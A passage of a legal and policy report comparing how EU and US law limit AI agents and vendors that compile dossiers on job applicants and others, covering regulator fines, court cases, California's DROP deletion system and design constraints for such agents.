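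A job applicant may be able to have a dossier erased without disputing its accuracy. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, she can demand erasure if the hiring firm no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. Most open-ended hiring dossiers would fail the legitimate-interest test, so the firm would have to erase them even if they were accurate. It may keep what it needs to defend itself against legal claims. Erasure may also destroy evidence for a rejected applicant's own claim, so she would do better to ask for a copy first.

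Article 21 also lets her object to processing based on legitimate interest for reasons arising from her own situation, such as hiding from a violent former partner. The firm must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. It must tell her about this right in its first message, clearly and separately from everything else.

### What can she correct if nobody keeps the file?

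Suppose a vendor's agent researches the engineer, confuses her with a woman convicted of theft, sends the dossier to a recruiter and deletes everything. She can exercise her rights over the recruiter's copy if she learns who the recruiter is. If she asks the vendor, it can truthfully say that it holds nothing about her. If another client then orders a dossier on her, the agent may make the same mistake.

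The CJEU addressed part of this problem in 2009, when it held that the right of access must extend to the past. The case concerned a Dutch city that, after a year, deleted its records of who had received a resident's data but kept the data themselves for much longer. A vendor that deletes both the dossier and the record of who received it is in a better position than the city, although a regulator could reasonably ask it to keep a brief record of who ordered research on whom. Job applicants will also be able to ask for the logs that the AI Act will require employers to keep for recruitment systems.

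Two complaints by noyb, Max Schrems's privacy organisation, concern a similar difficulty with chatbots. When ChatGPT answers without searching the web, it composes a new reply from patterns learned in training rather than looking up an entry on a person that an administrator could edit.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. noyb did not name the complainant, but Schrems told Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and it did not disclose which data had produced the date or where those data came from. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* adds that OpenAI offered only to block certain prompts.

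In a second, far worse mistake, ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in Norway, relied on the accuracy principle rather than on a failure to correct a stored record. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

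Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. The Austrian authority passed the first one to Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still showed it as pending late that year. The Irish authority also leads on Holmen's case, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after he complained. So it remains open whether blocking an answer counts as correcting it.

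A research agent's mistakes are easier to correct than those of a chatbot that answers from memory. ChatGPT stopped producing the story about Holmen after it gained access to web search, according to heise online. If an agent's mistake comes from an outdated page, the engineer can ask the website to change it, and the next dossier should improve. The National Law Review notes that a search engine can remove a result for one person on request, while the developer of a trained model can only filter what the model produces. A dossier vendor can similarly record that a particular court report is not about this engineer. That requires storing a little data about her, but blocking her name altogether would also affect everyone who shares it.

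But she should not have to find every mistake herself. The accuracy principle applies whenever a controller processes data, even if nobody has complained, so a vendor that deletes each dossier after a minute is still responsible for what it told the recruiter. If she has warned the vendor about the thief who shares her name and the next dossier again attributes the thief's conviction to her, the vendor could hardly claim to have taken every reasonable step.

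## What have European regulators done to scraping and people-search firms?

The rights to see, correct and erase a dossier are of little use unless an authority acts when a company ignores them. European authorities have acted against the maker of a browser extension that collected LinkedIn contacts, a face-search company, and a pesticide maker that kept files scoring people involved in a political debate. Most of the decisions with useful detail come from the French authority, the CNIL.

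### KASPR and the hidden contact details

KASPR is a Paris software firm owned by Cognism, according to SC Media's *LinkedIn data scraping nets almost $250K fine for Kaspr*. It sells a Chrome extension that gives customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit. The details come from a database of about 160 million contacts that KASPR built from LinkedIn and other websites, such as domain name registries. Customers used the extension for sales, recruitment and identity checks, and many of the people they approached complained to the CNIL.

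The CNIL fined KASPR €240,000, or about 0.15 cents per contact, on 5 December 2024 after consulting all the other European authorities. The CNIL's announcement, which the EDPB republished, lists four breaches.

The first concerned LinkedIn users who had limited who could see their contact details. KASPR collected details that users had made visible only to their direct connections and those connections' own contacts, presumably through customers whose accounts could see them. The CNIL held that people who set such limits on a professional network could not reasonably expect this, so KASPR had no legal basis for collecting the details. An employer whose agent logs in to LinkedIn through a recruiter's account could easily make the same mistake.

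KASPR also kept contacts for five years from each update, which generally happened when the person changed jobs. Someone who changed jobs every three years would have stayed in the database indefinitely.

The other two breaches concerned what KASPR told people. It started informing them only in 2022, four years after it launched the extension, and did so by an email in English. When people asked where it had found their details, it replied only that they came from publicly accessible sources. The CNIL accepted that KASPR might be unable to trace each phone number, but the company knew some of its sources and named them in its privacy policy. A dossier vendor whose agent logs every page it opens would find such an answer even harder to justify.

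The CNIL gave KASPR six months to comply, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. KASPR had to delete the hidden contacts or, if it could not tell which ones were hidden, write to the people concerned and use their data only for that purpose. According to the CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026), the company went further by deleting its database and no longer collecting anything from LinkedIn. It also stopped automatically renewing storage periods, began informing people in all the EU's official languages and answered the complainants. The CNIL closed the case in March 2026 without charging the daily penalty.

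The CNIL described the contact details that LinkedIn users had left visible to everyone as lawfully collected, and objected only to what KASPR did with them afterwards. This supports a sales team that wants a finance manager's job title and work number. It is much weaker support for a dossier, because a person who shows a phone number on a professional network is inviting business calls, not a description of her temperament. Not all authorities share the French view, since Italy's ordered Lusha to erase its Italian records.

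### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of people from websites and social media. Its software converts each face into a set of measurements. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. An investigator can often use those pages to find the person's name, and then much of what a research agent would find.

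Five European authorities have fined the company:

| Authority | Year of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 for ignoring the CNIL's order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from the four EU countries and the French penalty total €95.7 million. When CyberInsider reported on the cases, Clearview had not paid in those countries and was still processing Europeans' data. It has no office in the EU, and American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments.

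Britain is the only country where Clearview contested its fine in court, and the British courts have spent more than four years on whether the ICO had the power to impose it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal held that the company's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, because its customers were foreign police forces and government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling two years later, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of UK residents' behaviour and that serving foreign governments did not take a private company outside British law.

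The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026 and appears not to have ruled yet. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three grounds of appeal, relying on a summary by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case. Clearview argues that it does not itself monitor anyone in the UK, that its processing does not relate to monitoring by its clients, and that services to foreign states fall outside the UK GDPR in any event.

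The dispute about clients matters most to an American dossier vendor that claims it monitors nobody because it searches only once. If the Court of Appeal agrees that the law covers a foreign supplier whose clients do the monitoring, this defence will fail in Britain whenever a client uses dossiers to monitor staff. The argument about foreign states would not help a vendor that sells to recruiters.

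The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the ICO's findings or the £7.5 million fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Even if the ICO wins, that question would go back to the First-tier Tribunal.

Elsewhere, some of Clearview's opponents have begun to pursue its managers. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the chairman of the Dutch authority announced an investigation into whether they are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets countries add criminal penalties for some breaches, and Austria has done so. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU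 data collection* quotes noyb's argument that executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, so this remains a threat, but a company cannot avoid it merely by keeping its money outside Europe.

### Monsanto's scored files

The closest precedent for a scored dossier is a file compiled without AI for Monsanto, the American maker of the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2016, while Monsanto was trying to get the EU to renew its approval of glyphosate, its public relations firm, Fleishman-Hillard, scored more than 200 politicians, journalists, environmental activists, scientists and farmers in France and elsewhere in Europe on their influence, credibility and support for Monsanto on subjects such as pesticides and food. In May 2019 the press revealed the file, and seven of the people in it complained, according to Enforcement Tracker.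 BloombergQuint's *Monsanto Fined For Illegally Keeping Tabs on Politicians, Media* reports the CNIL's finding that Monsanto stopped using the file only because of the press reports.

The CNIL fined Monsanto €400,000 in July 2021, just under €2,000 for each person in the file. The company had not told these people about the file, and it lacked the contract that the GDPR requires between a controller and its processor. Monsanto was responsible as controller even though another firm had done the research, so an employer that buys dossiers from a vendor should expect the same treatment.

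The CNIL did not object to the file's existence. According to the International Business Times, it considered such lists legal if the data are lawfully obtained and the people listed could all reasonably expect to be included because of their public standing or line of business. A campaigner against glyphosate can expect Monsanto to know her views, but the same reasoning would count against a dossier on the engineer, who has no comparable public role.

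### Firms that buy data, and firms that ignore requests

The CNIL fined HUBSIDE.STORE, a chain of phone shops, €525,000 in April 2024. Brokers had supplied the company with prospects' details collected through online competitions and product tests. The entry forms had a prominent button for agreeing to marketing and a much smaller link for taking part without it, so people had not validly consented to the company's text messages. For phone calls, the CNIL accepted that a company may rely on legitimate interest if people are told, when their data are collected, that this particular company may call. Some of the forms did not name HUBSIDE.STORE, so people could not have expected its calls.

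The decision is most useful for showing that buyers must check their suppliers' compliance. HUBSIDE.STORE had put conditions in its suppliers' contracts, but according to the CNIL's *Commercial prospecting* (2024), it did not effectively check whether the suppliers met them, and a significant proportion of the files broke the rules. An employer whose vendor promises "lawful sources only" is in much the same position until it examines some finished dossiers.

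The CNIL later fined firms that trade in such data. It had made commercial prospecting a priority for investigation in 2022, and in May 2025 it fined Solocal Marketing Services €900,000 for using and passing on data without valid consent. The company had nine months to stop, after which it would owe €10,000 a day, according to EFDPO's *The French SA fines SOLOCAL 900 000 €*. On the same day the CNIL fined a smaller broker, Caloga, €80,000. Caloga restarted the storage period whenever a person opened one of its emails, even by mistake, according to Moldova's data protection authority, the NCPDP. It could therefore keep people's data indefinitely, much as KASPR did with the data of people who changed jobs.

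The CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026) describes a €300,000 fine against EXTIA, which recruits IT and engineering consultants. In 2024 EXTIA received 265 requests to erase personal data, mostly from job candidates. It failed to process 12 of them and told 27 people the outcome too late. Another 166 people had not been told the outcome when the CNIL examined the company, which informed nearly all of them during the procedure. EXTIA argued that it had automatically deleted many of these candidates' data, but the CNIL held that deletion does not relieve a company of the duty to answer. A vendor that deletes each dossier within minutes therefore still has to reply to people who ask it to erase their data.

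### Which breaches recur

The table shows the main breaches in these seven French decisions. Breaches of the rules on consent to marketing appear under "legal basis".

| Company | Fine | Legal basis | Storage period | Notice | Access or erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto, 2021 | €400,000 | | | Yes | |
| Clearview AI, 2022 | €20 million | Yes | | | Yes |
| HUBSIDE.STORE, 2024 | €525,000 | Yes | | Yes | |
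| KASPR, 2024 | €240,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solocal, 2025 | €900,000 | Yes | | | |
| Caloga, 2025 | €80,000 | Yes | Yes | | |
| EXTIA, 2026 | €300,000 | | | | Yes |

Five of the seven firms lacked a valid legal basis for at least some of their data, usually because they had obtained it through hidden profiles or misleading forms. Authorities can more easily prove failures of notice, access and erasure, because they need only show that a firm did not send or answer a letter. These failures also appear throughout the CNIL's other work. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* reports 14 decisions in 2025 on ignored requests for erasure, objection or access, and another 14 against organisations that failed to answer the CNIL.

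Inaccurate data was not the deciding issue in any of the seven decisions, although false statements may be the worst harm an agent's dossier can do. The CNIL does sometimes punish inaccuracy. In January 2025, it fined a home insulation company €15,000 for several breaches, including inaccuracy. But the people who complained about KASPR and HUBSIDE.STORE had received calls, so they knew that someone had their number. A job applicant rejected over a false claim in a dossier gets no similar sign that the dossier exists.

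### Small fines, slow cases and deletion orders

For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. HUBSIDE.STORE's fine was about 2% of its turnover, which implies sales of about €26 million. KASPR's €240,000 fine was 1.2% of the €20 million that the CNIL could have imposed, and the CNIL did not publish the company's turnover. Clearview received the full €20 million fine in France, but unless that fine is collected, it costs the company less than a €240,000 fine that is paid.

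Cases are slow even when the company cooperates. The CNIL fined Monsanto two years after the press exposed its file and five years after Fleishman-Hillard compiled it. It fined EXTIA about two years after receiving complaints, and Solocal three years after making prospecting a priority. KASPR had operated for six years before its fine. Caloga stopped operating in 2024, the year before the CNIL fined it. A small dossier vendor could sell its product for several years and close before an authority reached a decision.

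An order to delete data can hurt a company more than the fine that comes with it. KASPR lost the database its product depended on, which must have cost far more to build than the €240,000 fine. Clearview argues in the British case that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). But the CNIL also ordered Clearview to delete data, and Clearview did not comply. The KASPR order worked because KASPR was in Paris, where the CNIL could have collected the daily penalty.

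A deletion order would hurt a dossier vendor less than it hurt KASPR, since a vendor that researches each person afresh has little to delete. An authority would instead have to order it to stop using certain sources or to stop researching people without telling them. One practical lesson for such vendors from the KASPR case is that a company that does not record where it found each fact, and who could see it there, may have to delete lawful data along with unlawful data.

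### Has anyone acted against a profiling agent?

No European authority appears to have fined a company over an AI agent that compiles profiles of people, or to have announced a formal inquiry into one. However, *AI Agents and Privacy*, a blog post by CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, claims that the CNIL fined an American firm called Aethon Technologies €85 million in March 2026 because the firm's customer service agents chose on their own which databases to search for information on shoppers.

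The CNIL decision that the post calls "Decision No. 2026-087" almost certainly does not exist. The largest fine for March 2026 on the CNIL's list of sanctions, which includes organisations it does not name, is €15,000, for a ticket seller (CNIL, 2026). The number also does not match the CNIL's format, which for the KASPR decision is SAN-2024-020. The same post reports that Germany's federal commissioner fined a private AI company €45 million, but state authorities supervise most private companies there. The post is a poor source for that fine and for the Irish one it also describes.

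The CNIL's later announcements on its *Sanctions* page, which run to 29 October 2026, include no such case. The nearest is a fine of almost €825 million that the Dutch authority, working with the CNIL, imposed on Uber in August for automated decisions about its drivers. That case involved no research on strangers. Still, the fine is more than 3,000 times KASPR's, so an employer that lets a score reject applicants may be taking a larger financial risk than one that collects too much about them.

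The CNIL has so far published only advice on agents. In July 2026 it and France's advisory council on AI issued an exploratory note on agents and personal data, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. The Dutch authority's October warning to debt collectors followed a sampling exercise and carried no penalty. If a rejected applicant complained about an agent's dossier in December 2026 and the case took as long as EXTIA's, the first fine would come around the end of 2028.

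## What limits does United States law place on people-search firms and profiling agents?

A company in the United States can compile a dossier without a legal ground for doing so. Congress has never passed a general data protection law, and the First Amendment protects much of the gathering and publishing of facts. The limits come from separate laws on background reports, data deletion and home addresses, and from websites' terms of use. The engineer's protection depends on where she lives, who compiles the dossier and what the client uses it for.

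### When a dossier becomes a consumer report

Congress had dossiers in mind when it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970. The bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded their drinking, marital troubles and adultery, largely from conversations with neighbours. Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, filed against a hiring platform.

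The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates "consumer reports", which it defines by source, content and use. A report must come from a consumer reporting agency, meaning anyone who is paid to regularly assemble or evaluate information on people to supply such reports to others. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. And someone must use it, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or a few other things.

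Almost everything in a dossier bears on character or mode of living, and the Act has no exemption for public facts. The other two conditions exclude many dossiers, however. If the recruiter's firm runs its own agent, the Act probably doesn't apply, because the firm supplies nothing to a third party. The Act probably does apply if the firm buys the same dossier from a vendor that sells to recruiters. It doesn't cover a sales team's dossier, whoever compiles it, because the team isn't deciding whether anyone is eligible for anything. It also doesn't cover an investor's dossier on a chief executive, unless the investor uses it to decide whether to keep him.

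A buyer needs a purpose that the Act permits, such as hiring. Before ordering a report on an applicant, an employer must tell her in a separate document and get her written authorisation, as JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* explains. If the employer intends to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The agency must have the employer certify that it will follow these steps.

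The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". It must show people their files on request and investigate what they dispute, usually within 30 days. It must leave out most unfavourable information more than seven years old, though it may report older convictions. The seven-year limit does not apply to reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more, so it would give a senior engineer little protection.

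The accuracy rule concerns the agency's procedures, so one false statement does not by itself prove a breach. Matching people by name alone is a clear example of a bad procedure. The credit agency TransUnion used to flag people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers if they shared a first and last name with someone on it. A jury found that it had broken the Act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 of 8,185 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false flags in federal court.

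That ruling built on a case against the people-search firm Spokeo. Thomas Robins, who was out of work, complained that his Spokeo profile wrongly described him as married, well off and holding a graduate degree. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court over a breach of the Act unless they suffered a concrete harm, though an appeals court later decided that Robins had shown one. Littler's *California Courts of Appeal Split* reports that applicants have since brought more of these claims in state courts. California's appeal courts disagree about whether to require a harm. An applicant who loses a job because a dossier confuses her with a thief could sue in either system, but if she complains only of a missing form, whether she can sue may depend on the court.

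### Firms that say their reports are not for hiring

People-search firms have generally tried to stay outside the Act by telling customers not to use their profiles for hiring. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, rejects such disclaimers when a firm's conduct contradicts them.

Spokeo combined online and offline sources into profiles that could include a person's address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs. The FTC alleged that it marketed them to recruiters and background screeners without checking that buyers had a permitted purpose or that the profiles were accurate. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to say it was not a consumer reporting agency, but according to the FTC it did nothing to ensure that existing customers stopped using profiles for hiring. Spokeo paid $800,000 in June 2012 to settle the case, the FTC's first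 over the sale of internet and social media data for employment screening.

In 2023, two affiliated people-search firms, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, paid $5.8 million to settle FTC charges. The FTC alleged that they promoted their reports for screening employees and tenants despite their disclaimers. It also alleged that they told users that people had criminal or arrest records when the record was only a traffic ticket, and that their buttons for removing or flagging wrong information did not work as described.

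The vendor of a dossier agent would be in a similar position if it advertised to recruiters while its terms said "not for employment decisions". A vendor that sells only to sales teams, and closes the accounts of any recruiters it discovers, has a good defence.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares responsibility for the Act with the FTC, proposed a rule that would have left disclaimers with almost no legal effect. Under the proposal, a file would have been a consumer report if a recipient used it to decide someone's eligibility, or if the seller should have expected that. Firms selling data on income, credit history or debt payments would have counted as consumer reporting agencies whatever their customers did with it. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was not necessary or appropriate at that time. That leaves the courts to decide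 which AI products the Act covers.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026. Employers including Microsoft and PayPal use its software, which gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 and ranks them. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview.

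According to the complaint, Eightfold adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submit, collects location and device data, and infers people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. Employers then typically read only the highly ranked applications. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without the required disclosures, permission and chance to correct mistakes, so they do not have to prove that the scores are wrong or biased.

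Eightfold denies this. It says it works with what applicants choose to submit and what its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). In its motion to dismiss, it argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

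That argument has some support. In 2019 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a consumer reporting agency by licensing software that lenders used to assess borrowers. In 2015 a district court in California dismissed a similar claim over LinkedIn's tool for finding an applicant's former colleagues, partly because members had given LinkedIn the information so that it would be published. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether laws from the 1970s apply to AI developers.

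But Fannie Mae's software did not search for facts about borrowers' lives. If Eightfold gathers data from outside sources and uses it to score applicants, its work is close to what the Act calls assembling and evaluating. Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024 similarly treated developers as possible consumer reporting agencies if they used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score. The bureau rescinded the guidance in 2025, but as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out, that did not change the statute.

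The court may also consider an exemption for information solely about the reporting company's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. This exemption could cover a record of an applicant's use of Eightfold's website but is unlikely to cover a profile copied from GitHub.

The case moved from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case, apparently in September, and she appears not to have ruled since.

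A vendor of full dossiers, such as Nyne, would have a weaker defence than Eightfold. Nyne's briefings come from public sources, so it could not argue that the engineer had supplied her information by applying. By contrast, the maker of a general chatbot that a recruiter happens to use for research looks more like Fannie Mae.

### Rules on how employers use a score

Some American rules apply to a score whether the employer bought it or produced it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In June 2026 the court let one applicant pursue a claim that the tools treat gaps in employment caused by medical leave as a sign of disability. It also accepted that California's discrimination law may protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood,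 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). An agent that lowered the engineer's score for a year of illness could therefore expose both the employer and the vendor to a claim, but it would be much harder to sue over the search itself.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers that use AI in hiring decisions have had to tell applicants. Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do Californian regulations on automated decisions. Under the Californian rules, an employer that lets software replace human judgement in hiring must explain this to applicants and either let them opt out or document why an exception applies.

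### California's privacy law and public facts

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents, including job applicants, the right to see and delete their personal information and to stop companies from selling it. The law covers companies above a certain size and those that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, so it would cover most dossier vendors.

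But the Act does not treat publicly available information as personal information. The exemption covers government records and anything a company reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. It would cover most of the engineer's career history, conference talks and open blog posts. It would not cover a post she showed only to friends, and almost certainly would not cover a leaked customer file.

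In 2022 California's attorney general advised that a company's inferences about a person are personal information even if they are drawn from public facts. The opinion does not bind the courts, but under it the vendor could refuse to give the engineer its list of her talks and would still have to disclose the paragraph on her temperament and the score of 7.

### One request to every registered broker

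California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents request deletion of their data without knowing which brokers hold it. They can now make a single request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP), and every registered data broker must act on it. Four states regulate data brokers, but only California has such a system, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* (2026).

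California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, describes how the state's data broker deletion platform works in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). The platform turns the details a resident enters into hashes, scrambled codes that a broker cannot easily reverse. Each broker downloads the codes, scrambles its own records the same way and must delete any matches within 45 days. Someone whose email address has changed since a broker recorded it may not match, so entering more details improves the chance of a match. The duty began on 1 August 2026, and a recently passed law shortens the cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

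About 300,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by June, when CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) counted 581 registered brokers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* later reported 345,000 sign-ups, which is under 1% of the state's population. But when people had to write to each broker separately, most brokers received few requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

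A broker that fails to process a deletion request risks a fine of $200 a day for each person. If it ignored all 345,000 requests for a month, and held data on everyone who made them, it could be fined up to about $2 billion. Fines so far have been much smaller and mostly for registration violations. In January 2026 CalPrivacy fined S&P Global $62,600 for registering 313 days late. It also fined Datamasters, a Texas firm, $45,000 and barred it from selling Californians' data, after finding that it had sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions without registering. It later settled with three more unregistered brokers, around the time the deletion duty began.

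The deletion duty alone would do little against a vendor that keeps no dossiers. But Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* describes a second duty, which bars registered brokers from selling or sharing new personal information about anyone who has made a deletion request. If the vendor is a data broker, it would have to check its orders against the list of requests and refuse any for the engineer. This should be quite easy when a client supplies an email address, as Nyne's clients can, because the vendor can scramble it and look for a match. Matching is harder with only a name and an employer.

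Two exemptions weaken this protection. The Delete Act, like the privacy act, does not cover public facts, so a vendor could argue that it may still sell a list of her jobs and talks. Selling inferences about her is harder to defend, and Byte Back (2026) includes conclusions about people's lifestyle and beliefs among the data they can have deleted. The Act also excludes companies to the extent that the FCRA covers them. A vendor that supplies hiring reports would therefore be subject mainly to the federal FCRA, and one that supplies sales teams mainly to California's Delete Act.

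### Judges, officials and their home addresses

In July 2020 a lawyer went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, where he shot and killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. Salas later said that the gunman had compiled a dossier on her from information freely available online. That year New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their close relatives demand that a company stop disclosing their home address and unlisted phone number. The company has ten business days to comply, after which a court can award at least $1,000 for each violation. A 2022 federal law gives similar protection to federal judges, and other states have similar laws.

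Daniel's Law has led to lawsuits on a scale that general privacy laws rarely produce. Since 2024, Atlas Data Privacy has sued more than a hundred firms on behalf of thousands of police officers and other protected people. The firms argue that the law restricts free speech. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024, and the firms appealed.

These laws would be hard to apply to research agents, which can work out an address that no page states, as Paleka and colleagues' agent did from a family's email domain. To honour a judge's request, a vendor would have to store the judge's address and check each finished dossier for it. The engineer, who is not a judge or a police officer, could not make such a request.

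### What platforms can do

Platforms have sued firms that scrape them, and these cases determine much of what an agent can read. The lawsuits protect people's data only as a by-product, because the platform chooses whom to sue and receives any damages.

In the best-known case, hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. In April 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids access "without authorization".

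But the lower court found later that year that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by paying contractors who used fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop scraping.

Meta sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, for breach of contract. In January 2024 a judge in California ruled that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out, and Meta dropped the case. An agent that reads only public pages while logged out therefore faces little legal risk from platforms, though they can still block it technically. An agent that signs in must follow the terms of the account it uses.

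In January 2025 LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, which sold profile data to other software companies, alleging that it had created hundreds of thousands of fake accounts to collect the data. Proxycurl shut down that July, although its founder said the business had been bringing in about $10 million a year. In six months LinkedIn got roughly the same result that the French authority got from KASPR after several years, and it did not have to show that anyone's privacy had suffered. But LinkedIn sells recruiters access to its members' profiles, so it may not object to a dossier that draws on data it has licensed.

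### The recruiter's dossiers under both systems

Suppose the recruiter with 200 applicants orders an open-ended dossier on each from a vendor. This would probably fail Europe's legitimate-interest test before the agent began its research, but it could be lawful in the United States if every applicant signed a form. The table is based on the assumption that an American court would treat the vendor as a consumer reporting agency.

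| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm need to justify the search? | Yes, each purpose and kind of data | Only by having a permitted purpose, such as hiring |
| May the dossier cover hobbies and family? | Almost never | Usually, if the applicant has given permission |
| When does the applicant find out? | Within a month at the latest | Before the firm orders the report |
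| Does she see it before a rejection? | Only if she asks in time | Yes, if the report contributes to the rejection |
| What can she claim? | Compensation for harm she can prove | $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, or proven losses |
| What if the firm runs its own agent? | The same rules apply | The FCRA probably does not apply |

The American form would count for little in Europe, where regulators doubt that job applicants can freely consent. An American employer may refuse to consider someone who does not sign, and the permission can cover almost anything the agent finds. But the American applicant sees the dossier while the job is still open. If the agent has attributed a namesake's conviction to her, she can say so before the firm rejects her. The lawyer whom the German university rejected received €1,000 but had no chance to respond before the rejection.

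American law also gives employers more reason to worry about private lawsuits than European law does. If the firm wilfully skipped the forms for all 200 applicants, it would owe between $20,000 and $200,000, assuming one violation per applicant, plus any punitive damages and the applicants' legal fees. California's own background-check law sets a minimum of $10,000 per person, except in class actions. European applicants can claim only for harm they have suffered.

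The engineer who has not applied is much better off in Europe, where her case is even stronger than an applicant's. An American vendor could argue that a recruiter deciding whether to message her is not yet deciding whether she is eligible for a job. If so, the dossier is not a consumer report, and no one has to tell her about it. If she lives in California, she can use DROP, though it exempts public facts. In most other states she would have no comparable right.

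US and European law differ most when a firm runs the search itself. A European firm's duties stay the same, since it is a data controller either way. An American firm that stops buying reports and runs its own agent for $3 an applicant probably no longer has to ask permission, show anyone the dossier or investigate mistakes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 was aimed at the agencies that sold reports, and it covered most dossiers because few employers could compile their own. It will cover fewer as agents become cheaper.

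## What limits should agent designers build in?

An employer cannot assess each page as an agent opens it, so the employer has to build most of the limits into the software before the search. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to design their systems around the data protection principles and, by default, to process only the data necessary for each purpose. In its February 2026 guide, the AEPD applies this to agents and warns against designs that rely on "brute force" in the volume of data to get results. US law requires much less, but a vendor of hiring reports there would still need some of these limits to meet its duty of accuracy.

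### From legal duties to design constraints

The table turns eight duties into limits on an agent that an employer uses to check job applicants. Most of the tests need an invented person with invented web pages, so that the tester knows the right answers and does not expose a real applicant.

| Duty | Constraint on the agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, with an assessment before the search | The agent starts only when a form contains a purpose and a list of questions, and nobody can add a question without fresh approval | Ask it to "find out everything" and check that it refuses to start |
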